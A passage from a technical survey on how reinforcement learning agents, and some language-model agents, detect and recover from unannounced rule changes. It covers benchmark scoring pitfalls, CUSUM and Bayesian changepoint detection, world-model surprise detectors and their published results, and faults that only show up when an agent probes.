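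Agents that start at different levels are hard to compare by their drop alone because the one that loses more may still be the better player, as in the HackAtari results. Researchers can avoid this problem by training every agent to the same level, as in NovelGym, where all of them succeeded every time before the change, or by rescaling returns so that random play scores 0 and the best possible play scores 1. In a simulated walking task, Balloch found that agents that walked better before their thighs grew longer also tended to do better afterwards. This was the opposite of what Balloch expected, so it isn't safe to assume that weak agents look deceptively good after a change.

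Tests that include only harmful changes miss agents that never notice an opportunity, and the usual measures may not catch them either. When deadly lava became safe, six of Balloch's eleven methods had an adaptive efficiency of exactly 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. The likeliest explanation is that 20,500 steps was the first measurement after the change, and that the old detour already earned at least 95% of the maximum. Two of the six, ICM and GIRL, did not reliably find the new path, according to Balloch, yet they shared the best score. For a shortcut, a more useful measure is the share of the available gain that the agent captures:

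(final return − old return) / (best possible return − old return)

NovelGym has a similar case, in which a chest appears that contains every ingredient for the pogo stick, but an agent can ignore it and still succeed. The PPO agents' time to adapt was exactly 24,000 steps, which is the five-round minimum under the convergence rule. The only measured benefit was a saving of about three steps per task. The hybrid agents have no score because they start learning only when an action fails, and the chest doesn't cause any action to fail.

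An agent's total reward can rise while its performance on the task gets worse. In one NovelGridworlds test, breaking an object began to yield two items instead of one. The agent earned 10 points for each ingredient and 50 for finishing a bow. Its total reward rose, but its success rate fell from 92% to 29%, possibly because it was hoarding ingredients. Researchers therefore need to plot task success separately whenever the reward includes points for intermediate steps.

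Tuning is harder to spot from published results. If developers adjust a method's settings until it copes with the changes in the test, its score is only weak evidence of how well it would handle other changes. Balloch tuned the settings for the grid-world experiments on tasks without any change, and those for the walking task on a different problem, balancing a pole whose length changed.

Researchers can also mistake general skill for recovery. An agent can solve a hundred unfamiliar mazes without ever facing the mid-episode changes that Run and Ding warn about. They propose adding outdated evidence to an otherwise valid memory and measuring how far the agent's return falls. A large fall means the agent relies too much on old experience.

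### Recent benchmarks for language-model agents

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applies much of this protocol to language models. In each of 256 episodes, a model chooses actions for a series of cases in a setting such as factory scheduling or healthcare. Each case has eight numerical fields and four possible actions, and a hidden rule based on three of the fields determines each action's score. The model answers 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, it can invent up to 16 cases and see how every action would have scored.

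After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One field stops being relevant and another becomes relevant. The effect of a second field also reverses, so that a high value now favors a weaker intervention instead of a stronger one, or vice versa. The researchers choose the later cases so that the best action has changed in about half of them, and the size of the drop depends partly on that choice.

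The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for actions that are nearly right. For each case, p is the value of the chosen action on a scale from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best, and b is the average on that scale for a random choice. With both averaged over all cases:

calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Random choices score 0 on average and perfect ones score 1. To test whether a model knows what changed, the researchers ask it just before the change and again at the end which fields matter and in which direction. They compare the difference between its two answers with the true change, which always has three parts: a field that stops mattering, a field that starts to matter and a reversal. The score is F1, which penalizes both missed parts and invented ones:

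F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + invented + missed)

A model that finds two of the three parts and invents nothing scores 0.8.

Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the eight models, with a calibrated accuracy of 67.3% and a change-recognition score of 63.7%. GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9% and 47.6%. Two of the weaker models stayed close to chance throughout, so their accuracy could not fall much. The other six lost an average of 26.9 points of calibrated accuracy in the first batch after the change. Over the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. They had only five to seven batches to recover, so the result doesn't show how far they would have recovered with more time.

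For seven of the models, the researchers also ran episodes in which the rule stayed the same. Overall accuracy was 5.3 points higher on average in these episodes. The difference was 14.7 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but only 0.6 for GPT-6 Sol, even though GPT-6 Sol's accuracy also dropped when the rule changed. Wang and colleagues say that GPT-6 Sol was already near its ceiling, but that doesn't explain how both results can be true. Someone who saw only its two overall averages would conclude that the change had almost no effect on its accuracy.

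These control episodes don't provide a false-alarm rate, because the model answers a question about the rule only once, at the end. Without an earlier answer to compare, we can't tell whether it wrongly detected a change. The benchmark also doesn't record when a model first detects a real change, so it doesn't measure detection delay. It also includes 1,000 training episodes from the same generator. A model trained on them could learn that a change always comes near the middle and always has the same three parts, which would make a high score less impressive.

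*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) separates recovery from general skill differently, by comparing how each agent scores with and without its accumulated experience. The difference is the advantage that experience gives, and a negative value means the old experience has become a handicap. Results are aligned at the first task that the change affects. The study covers 20 models, 18 environments and 26 changes. Changes to resources caused the largest immediate loss of advantage, 40.3 points, but the size of the initial loss did not show how much of it would remain several tasks later.

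In the study's environments with two changes, agents averaged 55.9 over the first four tasks affected by the first change and 62.2 over the first four affected by the second. According to the study, this increase doesn't show that the agents became better at recovering, because the tasks and the changes were different and the second set may have been easier.

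## Deciding when the evidence is enough to declare a change

A detector receives a stream of numbers, such as the successes and failures of one action, and must decide when to declare a change. Suppose an action has been succeeding 90% of the time. One failure is weak evidence of a change, but if a rule change has cut the success rate to 30%, the action will probably fail each time the agent tries it while waiting for more evidence.

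The simplest detector raises the alarm after a fixed number of failures in a row. If trials are independent, its averages are easy to calculate:

| Failures in a row | Trials between false alarms | Delay in trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 110 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 10.5 |

Each extra consecutive failure the detector requires makes false alarms about ten times rarer but adds two to four trials to the delay. Every detector has some version of this tradeoff, but this one also discards evidence, because a single success resets its count to zero even if eight of the last ten trials failed.

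### The CUSUM procedure

Factory inspectors faced the same problem long before reinforcement learning existed. The control charts Shewhart introduced around 1930 judged each new sample on its own. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that Page's 1954 cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure detects small changes faster because it adds up evidence over time.

CUSUM first turns each observation x into a score, the log-likelihood ratio:

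z = ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

Here f₀(x) is the probability of the observation under the old rules and f₁(x) is its probability under the new ones. A failure scores ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95 and a success scores ln(0.3/0.9) = −1.10. The average score per trial is −0.79 under the old rules and 0.7 × 1.95 − 0.3 × 1.10 = 1.03 after the change.

For independent observations, the scores of a whole sequence simply add up. If the detector knew that a change could only have come at trial k, it would add the scores from k onward. Since it doesn't know k, it uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. It doesn't have to try all the starting points, because a running total W gives the same answer:

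Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + zₙ), with W₀ = 0

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold b.

Without the reset at zero, 1,000 ordinary trials would bring the total to about −790, and the detector would need about 770 trials after the change just to get back to zero. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* describes CUSUM as a repeated test between the old rules and the new, which restarts whenever the evidence favors the old.

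Suppose W is at zero when the success rate drops, and the next seven trials are two failures, a success, two failures, a success and a failure. W goes to 1.95, 3.89, 2.79, 4.74, 6.69, 5.59 and 7.53. With a threshold of 6.9, the alarm comes on the seventh trial. The two successes delay the alarm by lowering W, but they don't reset it to zero.

The threshold of 6.9 comes from how many false alarms the designer will accept. While the old rules hold, the ratio f₁/f₀ averages 1, so the product of the ratios from any given starting point has at most a 1 in γ chance of ever reaching γ. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, use this to show that a threshold of ln γ gives an average of at least γ trials before a false alarm. For γ = 1,000, the threshold is 6.9.

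In this example, the true average time between false alarms is about 5,300 trials, longer than the guarantee, because W moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold. The detection delay should be roughly the threshold divided by the average gain, or 6.9/1.03 = 6.7 trials, and the exact average is about 7.2. Declaring a change after three failures in a row is slightly faster but gives almost five times as many false alarms.

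### Lorden's limit on the delay

In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971), Lorden proved that CUSUM's delay is close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. For any detector that averages at least γ observations before a false alarm, the worst-case average delay is at least about

ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

where D is the KL divergence, the average score per observation after the change, or 1.03 in the example. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the bound to errors in a language model's output, gives an intuitive reading. Each observation supplies D units of evidence on average, and the limit on false alarms requires ln γ units before the alarm.

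Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms much rarer adds few trials when the change is large. Allowing one false alarm per million trials instead of one per thousand raises the delay from about 7 trials to 13. Small changes take much longer to detect. If the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8, D is only 0.044 and the delay for γ = 1,000 is about 155 trials. Veeravalli and Banerjee give an example in which the average of a noisy signal shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation. The shift is invisible in a plot of the data, and their detector took around 500 samples to find it.

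Lorden's result assumes that observations are independent, that both distributions are known exactly, and that there is a single, lasting change. It holds in the limit as γ grows. Fifteen years later, Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ if the threshold makes the average time to a false alarm equal to γ.

"Worst case" here means that the change comes after the least helpful run of observations. For CUSUM, that is when W is at zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that this measure also covers the case where an adversary uses the observations to time the change, so the change point doesn't have to be independent of past events.

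### Tracking the time since the last change

CUSUM requires the designer to specify in advance what the new rules will look like. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that avoids this by keeping a probability for every possible "run length", the number of observations since the last change point.

The method needs a hazard rate H, the probability of a change at each step before any data come in. If changes happen at random every λ steps on average, H = 1/λ. It also needs a model that predicts the next observation using only the data from the current run. For each new observation, it does the following:

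1. For each possible run length, calculate how likely the observation was, given the data in that run.
2. Multiply the probability of that run length by the result.
3. Assign a share 1 − H of the product to a run one step longer, and add the remaining share H to run length zero.
4. Rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that λ is 100 and that an action has succeeded in 18 of 20 trials since the last change. The model treats all success rates as equally likely at the start of each new run. The next trial therefore has a 14% chance of failure if the existing run continues and a 50% chance if a new run has just begun. If the next five trials all fail, the probability that a change has occurred rises from 1% to 4%, 15%, 39%, 68% and 87%. This calculation does not require guessing in advance that the new success rate would be 0.3.

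The designer still has to choose λ. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats it as a sensitivity setting, where smaller values make the detector quicker to infer a change. Adams and MacKay used 250 for daily stock returns and 1,000 for weekly counts of coal-mining disasters. The choice matters most when the evidence is weak. If an action starts failing 70% of the time, the detector will soon infer a change even with a poorly chosen λ, but it may not if the decline is slight.

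Memory and computing time per step grow with the number of observations, because each one adds another possible run length. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least likely run lengths once their total probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average memory and computing time per step then depend on the typical time between changes instead of the total number of observations.

Bayesian online change point detection outputs a probability for each possible run length, the time since the last change, so raising an alarm requires a separate threshold. An agent can also do without an alarm and weight its predictions by these probabilities. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applies this method to an agent that chooses among options whose payoffs can switch, using the rewards as observations. The method assumes each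 run is unrelated to earlier ones, so it gains nothing from past data when an old rule returns.

### What goes wrong for a learning agent

Both methods assume a steady stream of independent observations from a source that the observer doesn't affect. A reinforcement learning agent rarely has one.

The agent usually doesn't know what the new rules will be, and a CUSUM designed for the wrong change can be slow. If the success rate falls only to 0.8, the running total of the detector designed for a drop to 0.3 still decreases by 0.49 per trial on average. That detector signals a change only after a chance streak of failures, which takes about 270 trials on average, compared with roughly 155 for one designed for a drop to 0.8.

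When the new distribution is unknown, the generalized likelihood ratio test tries every candidate and uses the one that fits the recent data best. Another approach averages over the candidates. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, as false alarms become rarer, both approach the detection delay of a detector that knows the new distribution. However, neither can generally be computed as a simple running total, so the detector has to store and re-examine all past data. Restricting the test to a recent window limits the storage and computation, but the window has to be long enough for the chosen false-alarm rate. A third option is to design an ordinary CUSUM for the hardest change that the designer wants to catch. It needs little computation and sometimes beats the generalized test at moderate false-alarm rates, but it detects some other changes more slowly than necessary.

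Errors in estimating the success rate under the old rules cause false alarms instead. In the worked example, if the true rate before the change is 0.85 but the detector uses 0.9, the average time between false alarms falls from about 5,300 trials to about 900. An agent that has seen only a few dozen trials could easily make an error of that size.

An agent's observations depend on one another and on its policy. In a maze, the agent's next position depends on its current one, and a new policy leads it to different rooms. So the distribution of observations can shift even when no rule has changed. Haliem, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2021), in *Novelty Detection and Adaptation*, propose running a change-point test on an agent's stored experience. The test splits the record at each possible time, fits a distribution to each side, and declares a change if two distributions fit much better than one.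 It assumes independent samples, which an agent's experience does not provide. The researchers rely on earlier work to justify using it anyway, and their paper includes no experiments.

A more careful repair is to compare outcomes only when they follow the same action in the same state. In an ordinary MDP with fixed rules, these outcomes all come from one distribution, however the agent reached that state. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) therefore keeps a separate record of rewards for each combination of state, action and step within the episode. For each combination, it also keeps a record for every possible next state, entering 1 when the agent lands there and 0 otherwise. A change in the rules then appears as a shift in the average of at least one record.

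Monitoring every combination of state, action and step separately creates many data streams, even in a small task. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, there are 8,000 reward streams and 800,000 transition streams, and false alarms add up across them. If 1,000 independent CUSUM detectors each receive an observation at every step and each average one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the agent gets about one false alarm per step. To reduce the total to one per 1,000 steps, each detector must average about a million steps between false alarms, which roughly doubles the number of observations needed to detect a change.

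The larger problem is the wait for those observations. If the affected action comes up only once in 1,000 steps, 13 observations take 13,000 steps. A good policy lengthens the wait because it seldom chooses actions that appear inferior. Gerogiannis and colleagues schedule occasional episodes of random actions to keep collecting observations. These episodes earn less reward, and the agent can still detect a change only in places that random actions reach.

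A test can also guard against false alarms so strictly that it fails to detect real changes. MASTER, an earlier algorithm that restarts learning after an alarm, tests whether the agent's performance is worse than theory allows under fixed rules. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that in their simplest experimental settings, the test would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before it could trigger.

Finally, the agent's own learning changes the data. As the policy improves, rewards rise and the agent reaches parts of the environment it had seldom seen, so a detector that monitors either may raise a false alarm. An agent that keeps its policy frozen until an alarm, like the *Monopoly* player, avoids this problem but can't improve in the meantime. *DARLING* keeps the learner running and uses the data from its random episodes only for detection. The agent always chooses actions the same way in these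 episodes, so improvements in the policy don't affect them.

### Detectors for deep reinforcement learning

An agent cannot keep a separate record for every state when the states are camera images, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. Deep reinforcement learning methods instead monitor summaries of the agent's experience or behaviour.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, 2024) develops several such detectors. One monitors the joint distribution of states and actions, along with changes in the policy network's weights. In a pole-balancing task, the distance between successive versions of the network shifted noticeably when the environment changed at episode 750. However, the weights can reflect a change only after the agent has begun to learn from it, and they also change during ordinary learning. So does the joint distribution, since any improvement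 in the policy changes which states and actions occur together.

Another of Liu's detectors applies a permutation test to the agent's behaviour. Such a test measures the difference between an earlier and a later batch of behaviour, then repeatedly mixes the two batches, splits them at random and measures the difference again. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the others, the test declares a change. It doesn't need a formula for either distribution, but it has to collect a batch before it can decide, and the repeated shuffling takes computing time. The test also assumes that the samples are interchangeable when nothing has changed, which is doubtful for consecutive steps of an agent that is still learning.

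Batch or window size affects the tradeoff between delay and false alarms much as the CUSUM threshold does. A short window reacts quickly but is noisy, while a long one still includes old data after the change. In Liu's experiments, the agent's reward varied with window size up to a certain length, then stabilized.

A designer can also feed a neural network's surprise score into CUSUM in place of the log-likelihood ratio, but the guarantee for a threshold of ln γ no longer applies. That guarantee depends on f₁/f₀ averaging 1 under the old rules, and an arbitrary score doesn't have that property. The designer has to set the threshold from runs in which nothing changed. Checking a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 steps takes several hundred thousand steps of these runs, and the agent must behave in them much as it will when the detector is in use.

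## Using a world model's surprise as the warning signal

The obvious signal for a change detector to monitor is reward, since a deep reinforcement learning agent already receives it and its operators care about it. If the agent has a world model, the detector can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, which often reveals a change sooner.

After the key swap, for example, one failed attempt to open the door with the yellow key contradicts the world model's prediction. The reward for that step is zero whether or not the door opens, because only the goal square gives a reward. The rewards therefore look normal until the agent fails to reach the goal in the usual time.

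Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, leave reward out of their detector because even frequent rewards have to decline for a while before the drop is a meaningful signal, which may be too late when the stakes are high. Some changes don't lower the reward at all. If the submarine in the Atari game *Seaquest* gets unlimited oxygen, the agent can score as well as before, but the oxygen gauge on the screen stops falling.

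### What each signal catches and misses

| Signal | What it compares | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling reward | Recent reward with earlier reward | Changes that hurt performance, including changes to the reward alone | Changes that cost nothing; for a while, any change if rewards are rare |
| Prediction error | The predicted next observation with the actual one | Familiar actions that have new results | Small changes hidden among ordinary errors; changes to the reward alone |
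| Model disagreement | Several models' predictions with one another | Situations unlike the training data | New results in familiar situations |
| Bayesian surprise | The model's estimate of the situation before and after it takes in the current observation | Observations that don't fit the recent history | Changes too slight to alter that estimate; changes to the reward alone |

To measure disagreement, designers train several models on different samples of the same experience. All of these models have seen the yellow key open the door, so after the swap they would agree on the wrong prediction, an open door. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, found this weakness in tests on a simulated lunar lander. They multiplied every change in the lander's state by a constant and measured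 each detector's AUC, the probability that a score from the altered lander is higher than one from normal operation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Disagreement had an AUC of 0.54, while PEDM, which checks sampled predictions against the actual result, had an AUC of 0.79.

Prediction error can also miss changes. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026), an agent drives a model car, and the researchers put socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error barely changed because averaging hid a jump in the error for one variable, the car's angular velocity. Their system therefore monitors errors in both predicted rewards and predicted observations, and raises an alarm when either is more than three standard deviations from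 its recent mean.

A prediction error also doesn't show whether a change will last. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick. The error peaked, then returned to normal once the quadcopter had regained its balance. The rules had not changed, though an alarm would still be reasonable if its purpose were to trigger an emergency stop.

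Agents whose world models consist of explicit rules, such as one that Balloch built, can use a broken rule as the signal instead.

### The KL bound step by step

Zollicoffer and colleagues built their detector on DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model from images and practises inside it. At each step t, the model works with three things:

- The image, xₜ, is what the agent sees now.
- The history, hₜ, is a running summary of earlier states and actions.
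- The latent state, zₜ, is a compact description of the current situation. In these experiments it consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each.

The model assigns a probability to each possible value of zₜ, and these probabilities are its belief about the situation. It first computes a predicted belief from the history alone, then updates it with the current image. The KL divergence between the updated belief and the predicted one is called Bayesian surprise. Training reduces this divergence, so a well-trained model in a familiar environment needs only small corrections.

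The simplest detector would raise an alarm whenever surprise exceeds a threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that tuning the threshold requires some idea of how large the changes will be, which nobody has if the changes are truly unforeseen. They take the cut-off from the model itself by also running it with an empty history, h₀. They then measure how far the full belief, based on both history and image, is from three less informed ones:

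- A is its divergence from the belief based on history alone. This is the Bayesian surprise, and it is small when the history predicted the image well.
- B is its divergence from the belief based on neither history nor image. It shows how much the two together tell the model.
- C is its divergence from the belief based on the image alone. It is small when the image is nearly enough without any history.

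In symbols:

A = KL[p(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)]

B = KL[p(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | h₀)]

C = KL[p(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | h₀, xₜ)]

The step counts as normal if

A ≤ B − C

The right-hand side measures how much closer the model gets to its full belief with the image alone than with no information. The detector raises an alarm when surprise exceeds this amount.

Suppose the latent state records only whether the door is open, and that with no information the model gives each possibility 50%. Under the old rules, the agent uses the yellow key and the door opens. The model gives an open door a probability of 95% from the history alone, 97% from the image alone and 99% from both together. Then A is 0.02, B is 0.64 and C is 0.01, so the surprise, A, is far below the cut-off, B − C, of 0.63. After the swap, the door stays shut. The model still gives an open door 95% from the history alone, but it gives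 a closed door 97% from the image alone and 99% from both together. B and C are unchanged, but A rises to 2.91 and the detector raises an alarm.

The cut-off can also drop below zero. Suppose the closed door looked so strange that the image alone gave a 70% probability that it was open, while the full belief remained 99% for closed. C would rise to 1.14, and B − C would be −0.50. The surprise is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the detector would raise an alarm however small the surprise was.

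According to the paper's appendix, the inequality is a useful approximation rather than a strict guarantee. KL divergences don't behave like ordinary distances, so the inequality can fail when nothing has changed. The detector also needs a well-trained model, because early in training it flags everything. It has no threshold, so designers don't have to tune one, but operators also have nothing to adjust if they want fewer false alarms or faster detection.

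An alarm doesn't reveal its cause either, and the right response depends on the cause, as in the cannon experiment with people. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, found that Bayesian surprise grows as they add noise to an agent's sensors. They decide which sensors to ignore by choosing the combination of inputs that produces the least surprise. This works well when a camera is faulty and at least one other sensor still works. After a real rule change, the same procedure could favour whichever sensor shows the change least clearly.

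### RIQN and pixel reconstruction error

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the KL bound with two other detectors. One was the Recurrent Implicit Quantile Network (RIQN), which Danesh and Fern developed as a baseline in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021). A network with memory uses the past values of each observation feature, such as a joint angle, to predict a range of likely next values. Five versions of the network each draw several samples, and the anomaly score is the average absolute difference between the samples and the actual value. CUSUM, the running total of evidence described earlier, turns the scores into an alarm.

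RIQN can predict more than one step ahead, which helps it detect a sensor that drifts slowly. But a prediction made 20 steps ahead can't be checked for 20 steps, so the detection delay is at least that long. The networks also predict from past observations without taking the agent's action as an input, so an unusual action can look like a change in the world.

The other detector, PP-Mare, uses the same DreamerV2 model as the KL bound but compares images instead of beliefs. The model generates one image from its belief before receiving the current frame and another from its belief afterwards. PP-Mare averages the absolute differences between their pixels and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a tuned threshold. Every pixel counts equally, so a large but unimportant difference in the background can outweigh a difference in a small object that matters, such as a ball.

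### Results in MiniGrid, Atari and DeepMind Control

The researchers trained an agent in the normal version of each task, froze its policy and then recorded the detectors' alarms in altered versions. The tasks came from MiniGrid (small grid worlds), four Atari games and the DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies, which the agents saw as images). They tuned RIQN and PP-Mare separately for each task.

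The KL bound's false-alarm rate was at most 0.01 in every task. PP-Mare's was 0.03 in MiniGrid and no higher than 0.04 in any Atari game. RIQN's was 0.52 in MiniGrid and averaged 0.31 in Atari and 0.28 in DeepMind Control. The paper doesn't give the KL bound's exact rates, but if these are rates per step, as seems likely, a rate of 0.01 would still allow five false alarms in a 500-step episode.

The table shows the average detection delay in steps for some of the changes, with the AUC in brackets.

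| Task and change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: movement controls reversed | ≤0.01 (0.99) | 0.1 (0.96) | 2.3 (0.89) |
| MiniGrid: lava appears near the goal | 0.1 (0.73) | 0.2 (0.77) | ≤0.01 (0.76) |
| *Freeway*: all cars stop | ≤0.01 (0.99) | 2.6 (0.93) | 0.5 (0.98) |
| *Boxing*: one arm stops working | 52.6 (0.71) | 22.5 (0.61) | 347.5 (0.51) |
| Cartpole: heavier pole | 51.9 (0.80) | 45.4 (0.53) | 6.2 (0.92) |
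| Walker: mild image noise | 17.6 (0.57) | 50.9 (0.41) | 2.7 (0.88) |
| Quadruped: much stiffer joint damping | 112.9 (0.51) | 52.9 (0.42) | 103.0 (0.49) |

In MiniGrid and Atari, the KL bound usually detected the change almost at once. The broken arm in *Boxing* was harder to detect, perhaps because only one part of a small figure stops moving.

The DeepMind Control results are less favourable. When the damping in the quadruped's joints rose, the KL bound's AUC was 0.51 for both sizes of change, close to chance, and its alarms took about 90 and 113 steps. RIQN and PP-Mare did no better at telling the altered task from the normal one. A likely reason is that damping changes how a leg moves but not how it looks, so single images contain little evidence of it.

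RIQN also raised the alarm sooner than the KL bound in 12 of the 24 control tests, though in some of them this was probably due to false alarms. The paper reports that RIQN's false-alarm rate reached 68% in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole. A detector that raised alarms at random on 68% of steps would average a delay of under two steps after any change. When the damping changed in Cartpole, RIQN's delays were 5.3 and 1.7 steps, compared with 20.2 and 25.0 for the KL bound, but RIQN's AUC was only 0.54 and 0.52.

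But false alarms can't explain all of RIQN's advantage. It had a higher AUC than the KL bound for the heavier pole and for mild noise in all four control tasks. In those cases, its scores separated the altered task from the normal one better, even though its alarm setting was too sensitive.

The AUC figures for the KL bound use only A, the surprise itself. They show that surprise is often a good signal, but they don't test the cut-off, B − C. The comparison also omits surprise with an ordinary tuned threshold, so it can't show how much the inequality adds. RIQN was not the strongest possible baseline either. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that PEDM matched RIQN on Danesh and Fern's tests and did much better on newer tests in which the dynamics change.

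The KL bound ran about 500 times faster than RIQN in Atari and 1,300 times faster in DeepMind Control, partly because RIQN needs separate predictions for every feature. It is less certain how well the bound works with other world models. A version adapted for IRIS, a transformer-based world model, kept false alarms low in *Freeway* but took 13.4 steps to detect that the cars had stopped, with an AUC of 0.68.

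### The fake goal

A familiar object can trigger a world model's surprise signal if its effect changes. In the fake-goal experiment, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal in a MiniGrid task so that reaching it no longer finished the task. They counted an alarm as correct if it was raised when the agent interacted with the fake goal.

During training, the agent had always started on the left, gone through a door and finished on the right. It had no reason to turn round, so its world model had hardly any experience of the far side of the door. With the goal disabled, the agent kept moving and saw the door from behind. The detector flagged this view, although the door had not changed. The KL bound's accuracy was 0.49, PP-Mare's 0.46 and RIQN's 0.21. When the researchers trained an agent from both sides of the map before the change, the KL bound's accuracy rose to 0.91.

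The second agent's extra training prepared it for the test but didn't include a disabled goal. It taught the model more about the old world, so the rule change was still new. In that sense, the result supports the claim that surprise can be used to detect unforeseen rule changes when the model predicts the unchanged world well.

The choice of extra training is a bigger problem, because the researchers knew from the first experiment that the back of the door was causing trouble and added the missing experience. Designers who don't know what will change can't be sure where the agent will end up afterwards or which gaps to fill. The figure of 0.91 is therefore probably optimistic for a new environment. A fairer test would train the agent from random positions all over the map, without any particular change in mind, and then try several changes.

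Whether the alarm at the door was a mistake also depends on what the alarm is for. Domberg and Schildbach assume that the policy is unreliable wherever the world model predicts badly, because both learned from the same data. An operator who wants the agent to stop in unfamiliar situations might welcome the alarm. But an agent that responds by discarding its old experience would lose knowledge that is still correct.

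### Detectors published in 2026

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) uses the same divergence as Zollicoffer and colleagues but accumulates it over time. Every 100 frames, the detector takes the world model's training loss for predicted latent states, compares it with a moving average of earlier readings and feeds the difference into CUSUM. The moving average keeps ordinary learning from setting off the alarm. After gravity doubled in a walking task, the alarm came within 200 to 1,000 frames. None of the three runs had a false alarm before the change, but all three started from the same trained agent, so this is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. Yang also tried measuring surprise on each new step and found the signal too weak and noisy to trigger the alarm reliably, which suggests that a rule based on single steps, like the KL bound, may struggle in some tasks.

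Comparisons between detectors have also become stricter. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) showed that some scores rise towards the end of an episode even when nothing changes. One detector, which measures how quickly nearby trajectories separate, had an AUC of 0.90 when they compared scores from before and after the change, but 0.54 when they compared altered and normal episodes at the same time step. They also found that a good AUC doesn't guarantee a prompt alarm. PEDM had the best average AUC of eight detectors, 0.87, but its average delay was 272 steps out of a possible 334, because its threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data.

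In their later study, Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Their own method, ACTI, had the highest average AUC at 0.958, ahead of PEDM at 0.917 and model disagreement at 0.864. ACTI trains a forward model to predict the next state and a backward model to predict the previous one. It measures how unusual the difference between their likelihoods is for that point in the episode, then averages the result over the last 20 steps. The researchers recommend using only the forward model, because that version had a similar AUC and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Most of ACTI's advantage seems to come from how it processes an ordinary prediction error. In tests with medium-sized changes, averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUC, and adjusting for the time step cut the delay by about 16 steps.

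Neither of Mittag and colleagues' studies includes the KL bound, so these figures don't show that ACTI is better. ACTI's average delay of 11.1 steps was shorter than many of the KL bound's delays in DeepMind Control, but the researchers set ACTI's threshold to raise an alarm on about 5% of normal steps, compared with at most 1% for the KL bound. Even random alarms on 5% of steps would catch a change after about 20 steps on average. The environments and changes also differ, and five of the six environments supply measurements of the body's state instead of images.

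ACTI's headline score is also weak evidence of how well it detects changes in dynamics, because it averages over four faults, three of which alter only the recorded observations, for example by adding noise or setting some readings to zero. The fourth is a sticking actuator. ACTI's AUC was 0.81 for the lander with scaled-up movements and 0.72 for a change that built up gradually. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, no detector scored above 0.65 when the dynamics changed only for certain actions.

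## Probing for changes that normal behaviour does not reveal

Every detector described so far works only if the change affects something the agent observes. Suppose a robot arm's wrist motor has weakened to 35% of its normal strength. The arm's current job is to push boxes along a shelf, and its policy never moves the wrist. A weak motor behaves exactly like a healthy one when it receives no command, so the joint readings, camera images and rewards look the same as before. The fault will matter only when a later job requires the wrist to move.

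*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* calls such a change "dormant". A change is dormant under a policy π if every sequence of states and actions has the same probability with the change as without it. Given its first state, the probability of a sequence is a product:

π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

The fault changes P only for certain combinations of state and action. If the policy never produces those combinations, every factor stays the same, and so does the product. The weak wrist multiplies each command by 0.35, which has no effect here because the command is always zero.

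No calculation on the agent's ordinary experience can then show whether the fault has occurred. A detector raises alarms at the same rate before and after the fault, however much data it receives. D is zero in Lorden's limit on the detection delay, so the delay is infinite.

A fault that never shows in normal behaviour is an extreme case. If the wrist had to hold up a weight, it would receive commands all the time and the fault would show. If the policy used the wrist once in 10,000 steps, a detector that needed seven observations would wait about 70,000 steps. To learn more, or to learn it sooner, the agent has to probe by acting differently for a while to see what happens.

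### Testing one motor at a time

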